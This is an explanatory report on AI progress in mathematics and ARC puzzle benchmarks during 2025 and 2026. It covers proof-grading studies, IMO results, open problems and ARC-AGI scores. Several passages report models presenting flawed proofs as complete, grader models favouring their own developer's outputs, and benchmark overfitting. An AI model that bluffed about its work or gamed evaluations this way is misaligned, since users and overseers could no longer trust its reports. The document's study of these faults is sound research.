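Progress depends on the number of training problems as well as on computation. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the last 300 training steps added 16 points on the problems used for training but only 3 on new ones. By then the model was probably learning the particular 2,000 problems in its training set, so further progress would have required more problems as well as more steps.

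Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, built a forecast on the idea that a new technology improves fastest soon after its introduction. They used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It had found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues describe the horizon h of a model released on date d as

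h = γ₁ × b(d) × [1 + γ₂ × r(d)]

Here b stands for the quality of the base model and r for the quality of its reasoning training, with r set to zero for models that have none. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves that rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. The formula multiplies them because reasoning training helps more when the base model is better. If one curve starts to climb as the other flattens, their product can look like a single exponential for years.

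Ge and colleagues fitted this model to 15 leading AI systems released up to November 2025. Growth in the base curve began to slow at its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough adds a third curve.

Under this prediction, the reasoning term could at most double after June 2026, because an S-curve at its midpoint has reached half its maximum. The base curve, already past its midpoint, had less than a doubling left. Together, they would limit all later growth in the time horizon to less than fourfold. METR's trend would produce a fourfold increase in 14 months, by August 2027.

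The evidence for the model is thin. The model has six main parameters for 15 data points, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. When they fitted a single S-curve to the same horizons, its midpoint fell in June 2025, a year earlier than the midpoint of the model's reasoning curve. They presented the model as a plausible alternative to show how fragile exponential forecasts are.

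GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath and the Erdős problems show that progress in mathematics, at least, did not level off in the second half of 2026. They do not measure time horizons, so they can't directly refute the fitted curve, but they are evidence against a general plateau. There could still be a burst of progress while training is cheap, with the slowdown arriving later than Ge and colleagues estimated.

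### How fast another weak spot could close

A low score is a poor guide to how quickly a model could improve. Mao and colleagues took two versions of OLMo, saved at different points in its original training, that both solved 3.5% of a set of generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one version reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

Elicitation would close a weak spot very quickly, because a few hundred training steps or a thousand good examples can be enough. It works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, and researchers can check this before training by giving the model many attempts at each task. A weak spot where the best models fail all of a thousand attempts is likely to last longer. Closing it might take better pretraining, a stronger model to imitate, or a way to reward partial success.

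Once a test's problems and solutions have spread across the web, contamination could make a weak spot seem to close with little change in what models can do. Contamination probably accounts for less than a third of the jump in competition mathematics. The share could be larger for a skill that researchers measure with a single public test and never recheck on new tasks.

When training is cheap to scale up, the speed of improvement depends on how much training developers have already devoted to the skill. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, developers can't fix a weak spot that needs ten times more of it until budgets grow or methods become more efficient. But a skill they have hardly trained can still improve quickly at low cost, if they can produce enough practice tasks and check the results automatically.

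## 2025 to 2026: from numerical answers to proofs and open problems

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training, so the model was trained to reach the right number whether or not it could justify it. In spring 2025, reasoning models that matched top students on the AIME could write almost no valid proofs at the next level of competition. That gap closed within months, and during 2026 AI systems settled famous open problems.

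### Strong answers, weak proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify through the AIME and other contests. Like the IMO, the USAMO has six proof problems worth seven points each. The researchers ran the first models within hours of the problems' release, and every model attempted each problem four times.

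Four people who had been on a national IMO team, or had reached the final stage of selection for one, marked the proofs. Two of them marked each problem independently, using a scheme the researchers had built from checked solutions on a mathematics forum. They did not know which model had written each proof, except for five models that the researchers added later, which included the four that did best.

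The table gives the average total out of 42 for eight of the models. The last two columns show the marks that two language models gave the same proofs.

| Model | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
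| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The original R1, which had scored 79.8% on the AIME, and six other models each earned less than 5% here. Only one of their 168 proofs received full marks. The four best models earned nearly all their points on the two easiest problems. Three of them came out after the contest and may have trained on published solutions. The other, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 25%, the best result from a model released before the problems were public.

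USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the low scores reflect that difficulty as well as proof-writing ability. But the graders recorded the first error in each solution, and the most common kind was faulty logic, such as a step that did not follow from the one before. Some models, o3-mini in particular, skipped essential steps, calling them trivial. Models also tended to repeat one wrong strategy in all four attempts. Their algebra and arithmetic were mostly sound.

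Students who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always presented their solutions as complete. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof. A user without the training to check a proof could not have told which solutions were correct.

Petrov and colleagues linked some of these faults to training on final answers. Models put a final answer in a box even when the problem did not ask for one. On a problem that asked for all whole numbers with a certain property, Alibaba's QwQ correctly found that every even number qualifies but boxed only 2. Models also generalized patterns from a few small cases without proof. On the AIME, that habit often produces the right number and so earns the full reward.

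Automated grading went badly, even though the grading models had the marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as human graders did. It gave its highest mark to QwQ, so a developer who used its marks as rewards would have trained models to write like QwQ rather than like the best model in the study. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human ones, but it favoured OpenAI's models, awarding them 41.3% more points. The researchers suggested that existing training methods such as GRPO might not be enough for rigorous proofs.

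### Gold at the 2025 IMO

Four months after the USAMO, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. About 10% of the human contestants won gold and five scored 42, according to Dawn (2025). In 2024, people had translated the problems into Lean for DeepMind's systems, which took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, DeepMind's Gemini model read the original problems and wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit, which Willison considered much more impressive.

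IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists independently mark each proof, SpaceDaily reported. The organisers could not verify how much computation the companies had used or whether people had helped. A blog post about the contest, *IMO 2025* (2025), also objects to the phrase "officially graded", because consulting a few coordinators is not the same as the IMO's full marking procedure. These doubts concern the test conditions more than the mathematics, since both companies published their proofs for anyone to check.

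Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, a combinatorics problem like the two that DeepMind's systems had missed in 2024. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. A program could instantly check the answer, 2112, so the difficulty of grading proofs can't be the only reason both systems failed.

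The rise from about 25% on the USAMO to 83% on the IMO overstates how much models improved in four months. The first figure comes from a publicly available model answering in a single attempt, and the second from unreleased systems that used far more computation. Better use of an existing model could also make up much of the difference. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) had the public model draft a proof, search it for errors and revise it over many rounds. By their own assessment, it solved five of the six problems.

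### How to reward a proof

Neither company published its training method or explained how it graded proofs, which can't be checked against an answer key the way numerical answers can. OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Google DeepMind said it used new reinforcement-learning techniques on data that included theorem proving, gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints, and let it explore several lines of reasoning in parallel.

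One possible replacement is formal proof in Lean, which AlphaProof used in 2024. A computer checks each proof, so a bluff gets no credit. But someone has to state the problem in Lean first, and a small error can make an otherwise correct proof fail. Formal proof also makes little use of what a language model has learned from mathematics written in prose.

Another option is a second model that marks prose proofs against a rubric, a list of the steps that earn points. Partial credit helps with the hardest problems, on which every attempt may fail. Suppose that one of eight failed attempts earns 2 points out of 7 for a useful lemma and the others earn 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.66, so the advantage of the partial proof is

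(2 − 0.25) / 0.66 ≈ +2.65

A single correct answer among eight would receive exactly the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. A lenient grader is dangerous for the same reason. If it wrongly gives 2 points to one bluff out of eight, training reinforces the bluff as strongly as it would a real success.

DeepSeek addressed this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It trained a grading model, called a verifier, on proofs that experts had marked 0, 0.5 or 1. It also trained a further model to check that the errors the verifier listed were real, since a verifier could otherwise give the right mark for invented reasons. The model that wrote the proofs had to mark its own work as well. If s is the verifier's mark and s′ the model's own, the reward was roughly

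0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s − s′|)

leaving aside factors for format and for the quality of the written self-assessment. A failed proof that the model marks as perfect earns 0, but a failed proof that it marks as failed earns 0.24. Honesty about a failure therefore pays, though much less than a correct proof, which can earn 1. The model could then use the same skill at test time to find and repair errors before submitting.

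DeepSeek's model also solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, and the company released it openly that November. Its result shows that developers can train a model to write olympiad proofs without a formal checker, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have used different methods. DeepSeek's method still needs experts to mark the first proofs, so it takes longer to set up than training on AIME answers.

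### A perfect score in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, the lightest in a family of models from the Chinese social-media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei's Celia also got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants did too. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said it allowed no human intervention and sent its proofs to the IMO's organisers for grading.

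The best announced AI scores at the IMO rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, one more problem each year. The exam's content and difficulty vary a great deal from year to year, so these steps are less regular than they look. With two systems at the maximum score, the IMO can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

### Open problems settled in 2026

Contest problems have solutions that a strong student can find in a few hours, but nobody knows in advance how long the solution to an open problem will be, or even whether the conjecture is true.

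In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a transformation built from polynomials passes a simple test for being reversible near every point, then other polynomials reverse it everywhere. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that people can verify the counterexample very quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force.

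In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It wrote out its results fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). On 6 October the company released 377 further results. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof uses unexpected connections between well-known concepts, although mathematicians had expected it to need new ones, according to experts interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

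A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with the company's model Claude to prove a stronger form, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, almost all of OpenAI's 377 results came from a simple prompt, while Alpöge drew on his own expertise over many rounds of work with Claude. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do with little help than the November proof, which shows what an expert and an AI system can do together.

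Claude's attempts to write the proof as readable text came to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that the Lean community announced its full confidence in the proof the next day. A program had checked an argument that no person had read in full. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. In spring 2025, people had to read every proof to catch those that only looked convincing. Lean removes that need whenever a model can produce a formal version. Understanding the proof is then a separate job, which Aaronson expected to take mathematicians years.

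### High-rank elliptic curves

Some successes came without a new idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rank is the number of independent families among its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. Mathematicians needed 18 years to raise the record from 28 to 29. In August 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find a curve of rank at least 30 and, three days later, one of rank at least 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used a relatively simple prompt.

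Epoch AI had set rank 30 as a challenge in *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, hoping that an AI system would need a useful new idea to reach it. But the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, quoted in October by theHigherGeometer (2026), said that someone had reverse-engineered Claude's curves and found that they used earlier work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. He complained that nobody had credited that work at the time. Still, Claude's curves are not in the family that *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (2026) describes, which includes a curve of rank at least 28. The evidence suggests that Claude extended a human method rather than replacing it.

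Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li have since found a curve of rank at least 32, according to *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026). In November, Quanta Magazine described the race as showing AI's current limits. The search for record curves suits AI well because a computer can easily check a proposed curve by testing its points. Whether ranks can grow without limit remains an open question. No finite list of record curves can prove that they do, and settling the question would take a proof about all elliptic curves.

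### Visible stages, close together

AI moved from contests to research in stages. In October 2025, according to Lean's timeline, someone resolved problem 707 on the list of Erdős problems with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, meaning that AI wrote the code from plain-language instructions. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions right in a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Before the work on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself. That attempt failed but produced a smaller new result about the Riemann zeta function.

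People had little time to react between these stages. Only 41 days passed between OpenAI's release of the quasi-Riemann proof and 16 November, when Alpöge says he obtained the full proof. The evening before Alpöge announced it, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

A single famous problem is also a poor measure of pace, because it shows no progress until it is solved. The share of a fixed set of problems that AI can solve is more informative, but it depends heavily on the set. The best model in June answered most of the First Proof questions, while GPT-6 Astra later solved only 3% of Epoch AI's open Erdős problems. Lists of solved problems leave out the failures, so AI could be failing on most of the open problems people give it despite its successes in 2026.

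## 2025 to 2026: the second ARC benchmark

In March 2025, three months after the o3 result, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. The o3 model that went on sale that April scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort but under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Language models had done poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, but the best models reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in little more than a year. Practice on similar puzzles probably accounts for part of the gain.

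### Harder puzzles in the same format

Chollet and colleagues kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the rules more complex and raised what Chollet calls generalisation difficulty. They also dropped puzzles that the program searches of 2020 had solved. Many tasks combine several rules, or make one rule depend on something else in the grid. In the column puzzle described earlier, the colour of a top cell fills the column below it. A harder version might fill the column if the grid has a grey border and the row if it has none, so the solver must find a condition as well as a rule.

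The hidden tasks form a semi-private set and a private set, with 120 tasks each. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two people solved every task that the makers kept. ARC Prize can therefore say that people solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but that figure follows from how it selected the tasks. Suppose eight people try a task and each has only a 50% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

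1 − 0.5⁸ − 8 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.96

so almost every such task would qualify, although a typical person would fail half of them. The competition's 85% target is not a measurement of human ability either.

### From 3% to 85%

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the best commercial model it had verified, with a score of 37.6% at $2.20 per task. It apparently left out Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45% at $77.16 per task, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). A system the AI company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than both. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an updated Deep Think reached about 85%.

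| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | under 3% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | late 2025 | 45% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 54% | $30.57 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | early 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | first half of 2026 | 85.0% | $1.87 |

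From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose by nearly 5 points a month, close to the pace at which OpenAI's released models had improved on ARC-AGI-1. They then rose another 47 points in at most seven months. Costs also fell. GPT-5.5 cost about a sixteenth as much per task as Poetiq's system and solved far more of the tasks.

The harder puzzles quickly became manageable for Anthropic's models. Earlier in 2025, ARC Prize had measured a score of 35.7% for Claude Opus 4 on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $1.25 per task. Opus 4.5, with a larger reasoning budget, did about as well on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

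### Refinement loops

Poetiq got its result with a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a solution, a program tests it, and the model uses the result to improve it. Greenblatt's method of 2024 included one round of such correction. Poetiq's harness has the model write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, and has the model fix any errors, as The Decoder describes. On the column puzzle, a loop of this kind might go as follows:

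1. The model reads the example pairs and writes a program for the rule "make three cells in the column red".
2. The harness runs the program on both example inputs. The output is right for the first pair and wrong for the second, where the column is blue and four cells long.
3. The harness shows the model its wrong grid next to the correct one.
4. The model rewrites the program so that the top cell's colour fills the column to the bottom. The new program reproduces both examples.
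5. The harness runs it on the test input to get an answer.

Poetiq then combines the answers from several independent runs. Other developers varied the method. Berman's newer system revises rules written in plain English, while E. Pang's system writes Python and builds a library of useful code as it goes.

The loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points and its cost about 38-fold, or roughly 4.4 points per doubling of cost. Deep Think, Google's own system for longer reasoning, gained 14 points over Gemini 3 Pro for about 95 times the cost, or 2.1 points per doubling. Checking a rule against the examples seems to have been a better use of money than reasoning for longer. Chollet and colleagues found that Deep Think used 138,000 tokens of reasoning on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96.

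The loop could not have produced this gain with a weak model. The model has to propose a nearly correct rule before a test can help repair it, and ARC Prize noted that the model still needs enough knowledge of the kind of task. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task, so the gain did not depend on a peculiarity of Google's model.

### Tiny networks trained on puzzles

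Refinement can also happen inside a network that was not pretrained on text. The Tiny Recursive Model, for which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the top paper prize in 2025, learns only from puzzles. It has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as DeepSeek's R1.

The Tiny Recursive Model works with the puzzle x, a draft answer y, and a set of internal numbers z that serve as working memory. In each improvement step, it updates z several times using x, y and the current z, then uses the new z to revise y. It can take up to 16 steps, so it can correct an early mistake in the grid, whereas a language model that writes a grid cell by cell has to build on what it has already written. The network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

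Liao and Gu's CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values on each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The training looks for the shortest complete description of the puzzle:

total length = length of the rule + length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained

"The top colour fills the column" is a short rule that fully explains the column puzzle. "Make three cells red" is just as short, but the second example would still have to be described cell by cell. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

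Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a similar drop. His small network, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, scored 44% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. None of these networks was trained on web data, so they did much worse on the new benchmark because its puzzles are harder, not because they had seen the old ones online.

Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks can be solved without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) introduced AlexNot, which searches for short programs with the help of hand-written pattern detectors. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public tasks, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each.

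### The competition results

The 2025 competition had 1,455 teams and ended in November. The winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private tasks at 20 cents per task. NVARC combined test-time training, the method behind the 2024 winner, with a large set of artificial puzzles and components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. The ARChitects, who had won in 2024 with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%.

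A year later, in the results of 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had the top score of 91.25%, and three other teams also passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

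The entries ran offline, so they could not use GPT-5.5 or any other commercial model. Teams also could not adjust their systems to the final test. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, entrants saw only their scores on the semi-private set until the competition closed, and scores on the private set determined the winners.

In December 2025, ARC Prize judged that high accuracy on such puzzles had become mainly a matter of engineering, but that reaching it efficiently still required new scientific ideas. A year later, four teams reached high accuracy within the competition's computing limits, so either the new ideas came quickly or engineering achieved more than ARC Prize expected.

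### How developers can overfit a private test

A system is overfitted when it has learned the details of its training material so closely that it does badly on anything else. Hidden test tasks normally expose this, because a system that has memorised the public answers fails on them. They are less effective when they closely resemble the public tasks.

Suppose the public and private puzzles use the same 100 kinds of rule, and a model has practised 80 of them on public tasks and artificial variants. It could solve 80% of the private tasks without having seen any of them, and still fail every puzzle built from a new kind of rule. Its private score would correctly predict its performance on further puzzles from the same makers, but would greatly overstate its ability to handle novelty, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. Vakde considers ARC a convenient research tool partly because every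 concept in the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks.

Chollet and colleagues believe that this kind of overfitting has affected both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to bare digits by colour, as in "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", and these are the colours that ARC's own display assigns to them. They could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate.

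*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* reports an experiment that gives a rough idea of the effect's size. Mitchell's group replaced the ten digits with symbols such as !, ? and &, which leaves each puzzle's logic unchanged, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public evaluation tasks.

| Benchmark | Digits (two runs) | Symbols (two runs) |
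|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

With new symbols in place of digits, the model kept on average about 82% of its ARC-AGI-1 score and 66% of its ARC-AGI-2 score. The researchers attributed the loss to overfitting to ARC's digits. Some of it may instead reflect unfamiliar input, since models train on far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation marks. The experiment could also understate overfitting, because changing the symbols doesn't remove the benefit of having practised ARC's kinds of rule.

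### Rules, pictures and perception

Mitchell's group found that other models besides o3 also solved the simpler ConceptARC puzzles with wrong or unintended rules. When the models were given text input and Python, such rules accompanied about 27% of the correct grids for o3 and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the rarest colour codes in ascending order and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour.

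In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the model's grid followed from the rule it stated, whether or not the grid was correct. This suggests that the models usually used the rules they stated, but doesn't prove it. The models' rules tended to mention cells, rows and values, while people's more often mentioned objects and shapes. However, the people saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same numerical shortcuts if they had to work from digits.

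With pictures, the models' problem was almost the reverse. This table gives results on images at medium effort, with Python available.

| Model | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People produced the correct grid 73% of the time. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, so grid accuracy understated how often they had found the rule.

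Much of this failure seems to come from misreading the image. The models often got the size of the grid wrong. Without Python, more reasoning did not help o3, which scored 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium effort. Access to Python raised the medium-effort score to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to locate the cells. Wang and colleagues separated perception from reasoning more directly on other abstract puzzles. They had a model describe each image in words, and then had a model look for the rule using only the descriptions. Accuracy rose, and they traced most of the failures they inspected to perception.

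In official ARC testing, models usually receive the grids as digits, so trouble with images cannot directly explain their scores. But Bober-Irizar's results suggested that models also have trouble reading large grids as digits. The ARChitects' 2025 results support this, since a network designed to handle two dimensions did substantially better than their 2024 system. Some of the progress on ARC is therefore probably progress in reading grids, which is a real improvement but a narrower one than better reasoning.

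### How general the gain was

The competition winners' scores are weak evidence of general ability, because the teams built their systems for ARC. Poetiq's solver is also specific to ARC, though the company says the broader system behind it is designed for general use, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5's score of 85% is better evidence, because the model is general-purpose and had probably never seen the tasks. The symbol experiment, which tested an earlier model, suggests that a model could keep well over half of such a score if the notation changed. Most likely, general models became much better at inferring rules from small grids, and practice on ARC-like material raised scores by a smaller amount that nobody has measured.

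Chollet and colleagues argued that reasoning models can reliably master a field if their training covers the relevant knowledge and each attempt can be checked. ARC-AGI-2 met both conditions, since the web is full of ARC material and every puzzle comes with examples to test a rule on. The scores are therefore weak evidence that skill at these puzzles carries over to fields that don't meet both. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on the interactive version with ARC Prize's standard harness, according to the organization's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score is stronger evidence of general ability because the model had to discover both the rules and the goal by acting.

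## 2026: the interactive ARC benchmark

In the first two versions of ARC, the solver starts with a few worked examples of the rule. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March, consists of small video games with no examples, instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The best language model scored about 0.5% at launch. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 3 September, though only in a setup that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

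### How the games and the scoring work

The benchmark has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind, because they believed models had overfitted the earlier versions of the benchmark.

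In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. A small picture in the top left corner shows the target. The player has to discover what the keys do, realise that the picture is the goal, and turn the container the right way before each dip. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, and two never got past the second level.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns by counting actions. Time spent thinking costs nothing. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the player needs a actions, the score is

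level score = (h / a)²

with a cap of 115%. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one who takes five times as many gets 4%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, with the second level worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level of a six-level game, and a player finishes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 100 actions, then gets stuck. The level scores are 100%, 25% and 4%, and the six weights add up to 21, so the score for the game is

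(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) / 21 ≈ 7.7%

A player can thus finish half the levels and still score under 8%. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since the level would have earned at most 4%. But a model stopped on one level also cannot play the later ones.

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's count, which let one lucky run set the standard. Most games had about ten players. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two people finished, so it can say that people solve 100% of them.

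A typical person scores much lower than 100%. In ARC Prize's data on the public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games. The forum user momom2 likened contrasting "100%" for people with under 1% for AI to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The complaint about the 100% is fair, but the models of early 2026 were still very far behind 48%.

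### Three recurring errors

In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 of their runs on the public games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution to each game, and a person checked the findings. Three errors recurred across the runs.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target, and it scored zero.

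The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It then wasted actions on that theory.

Finally, a model could win a level with a mistaken account of the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but it kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

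When it failed, Opus 4.7 tended to stick to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right theory but moved on to others. The comparison is a little uneven because GPT-5.5's official runs did not include its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to run it again with a prompt that asked for explanations.

### Scores from March to December

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July and was the first leading model to finish a whole game in ARC Prize's official tests. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto quotes ARC Prize's comments that Sol almost always identified a game's basic mechanics but failed later, when it had to combine them into a long plan. Alberto noted that if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year.

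The table shows ARC Prize's scores for general-purpose models. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | 0.18% | – |
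| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | by December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

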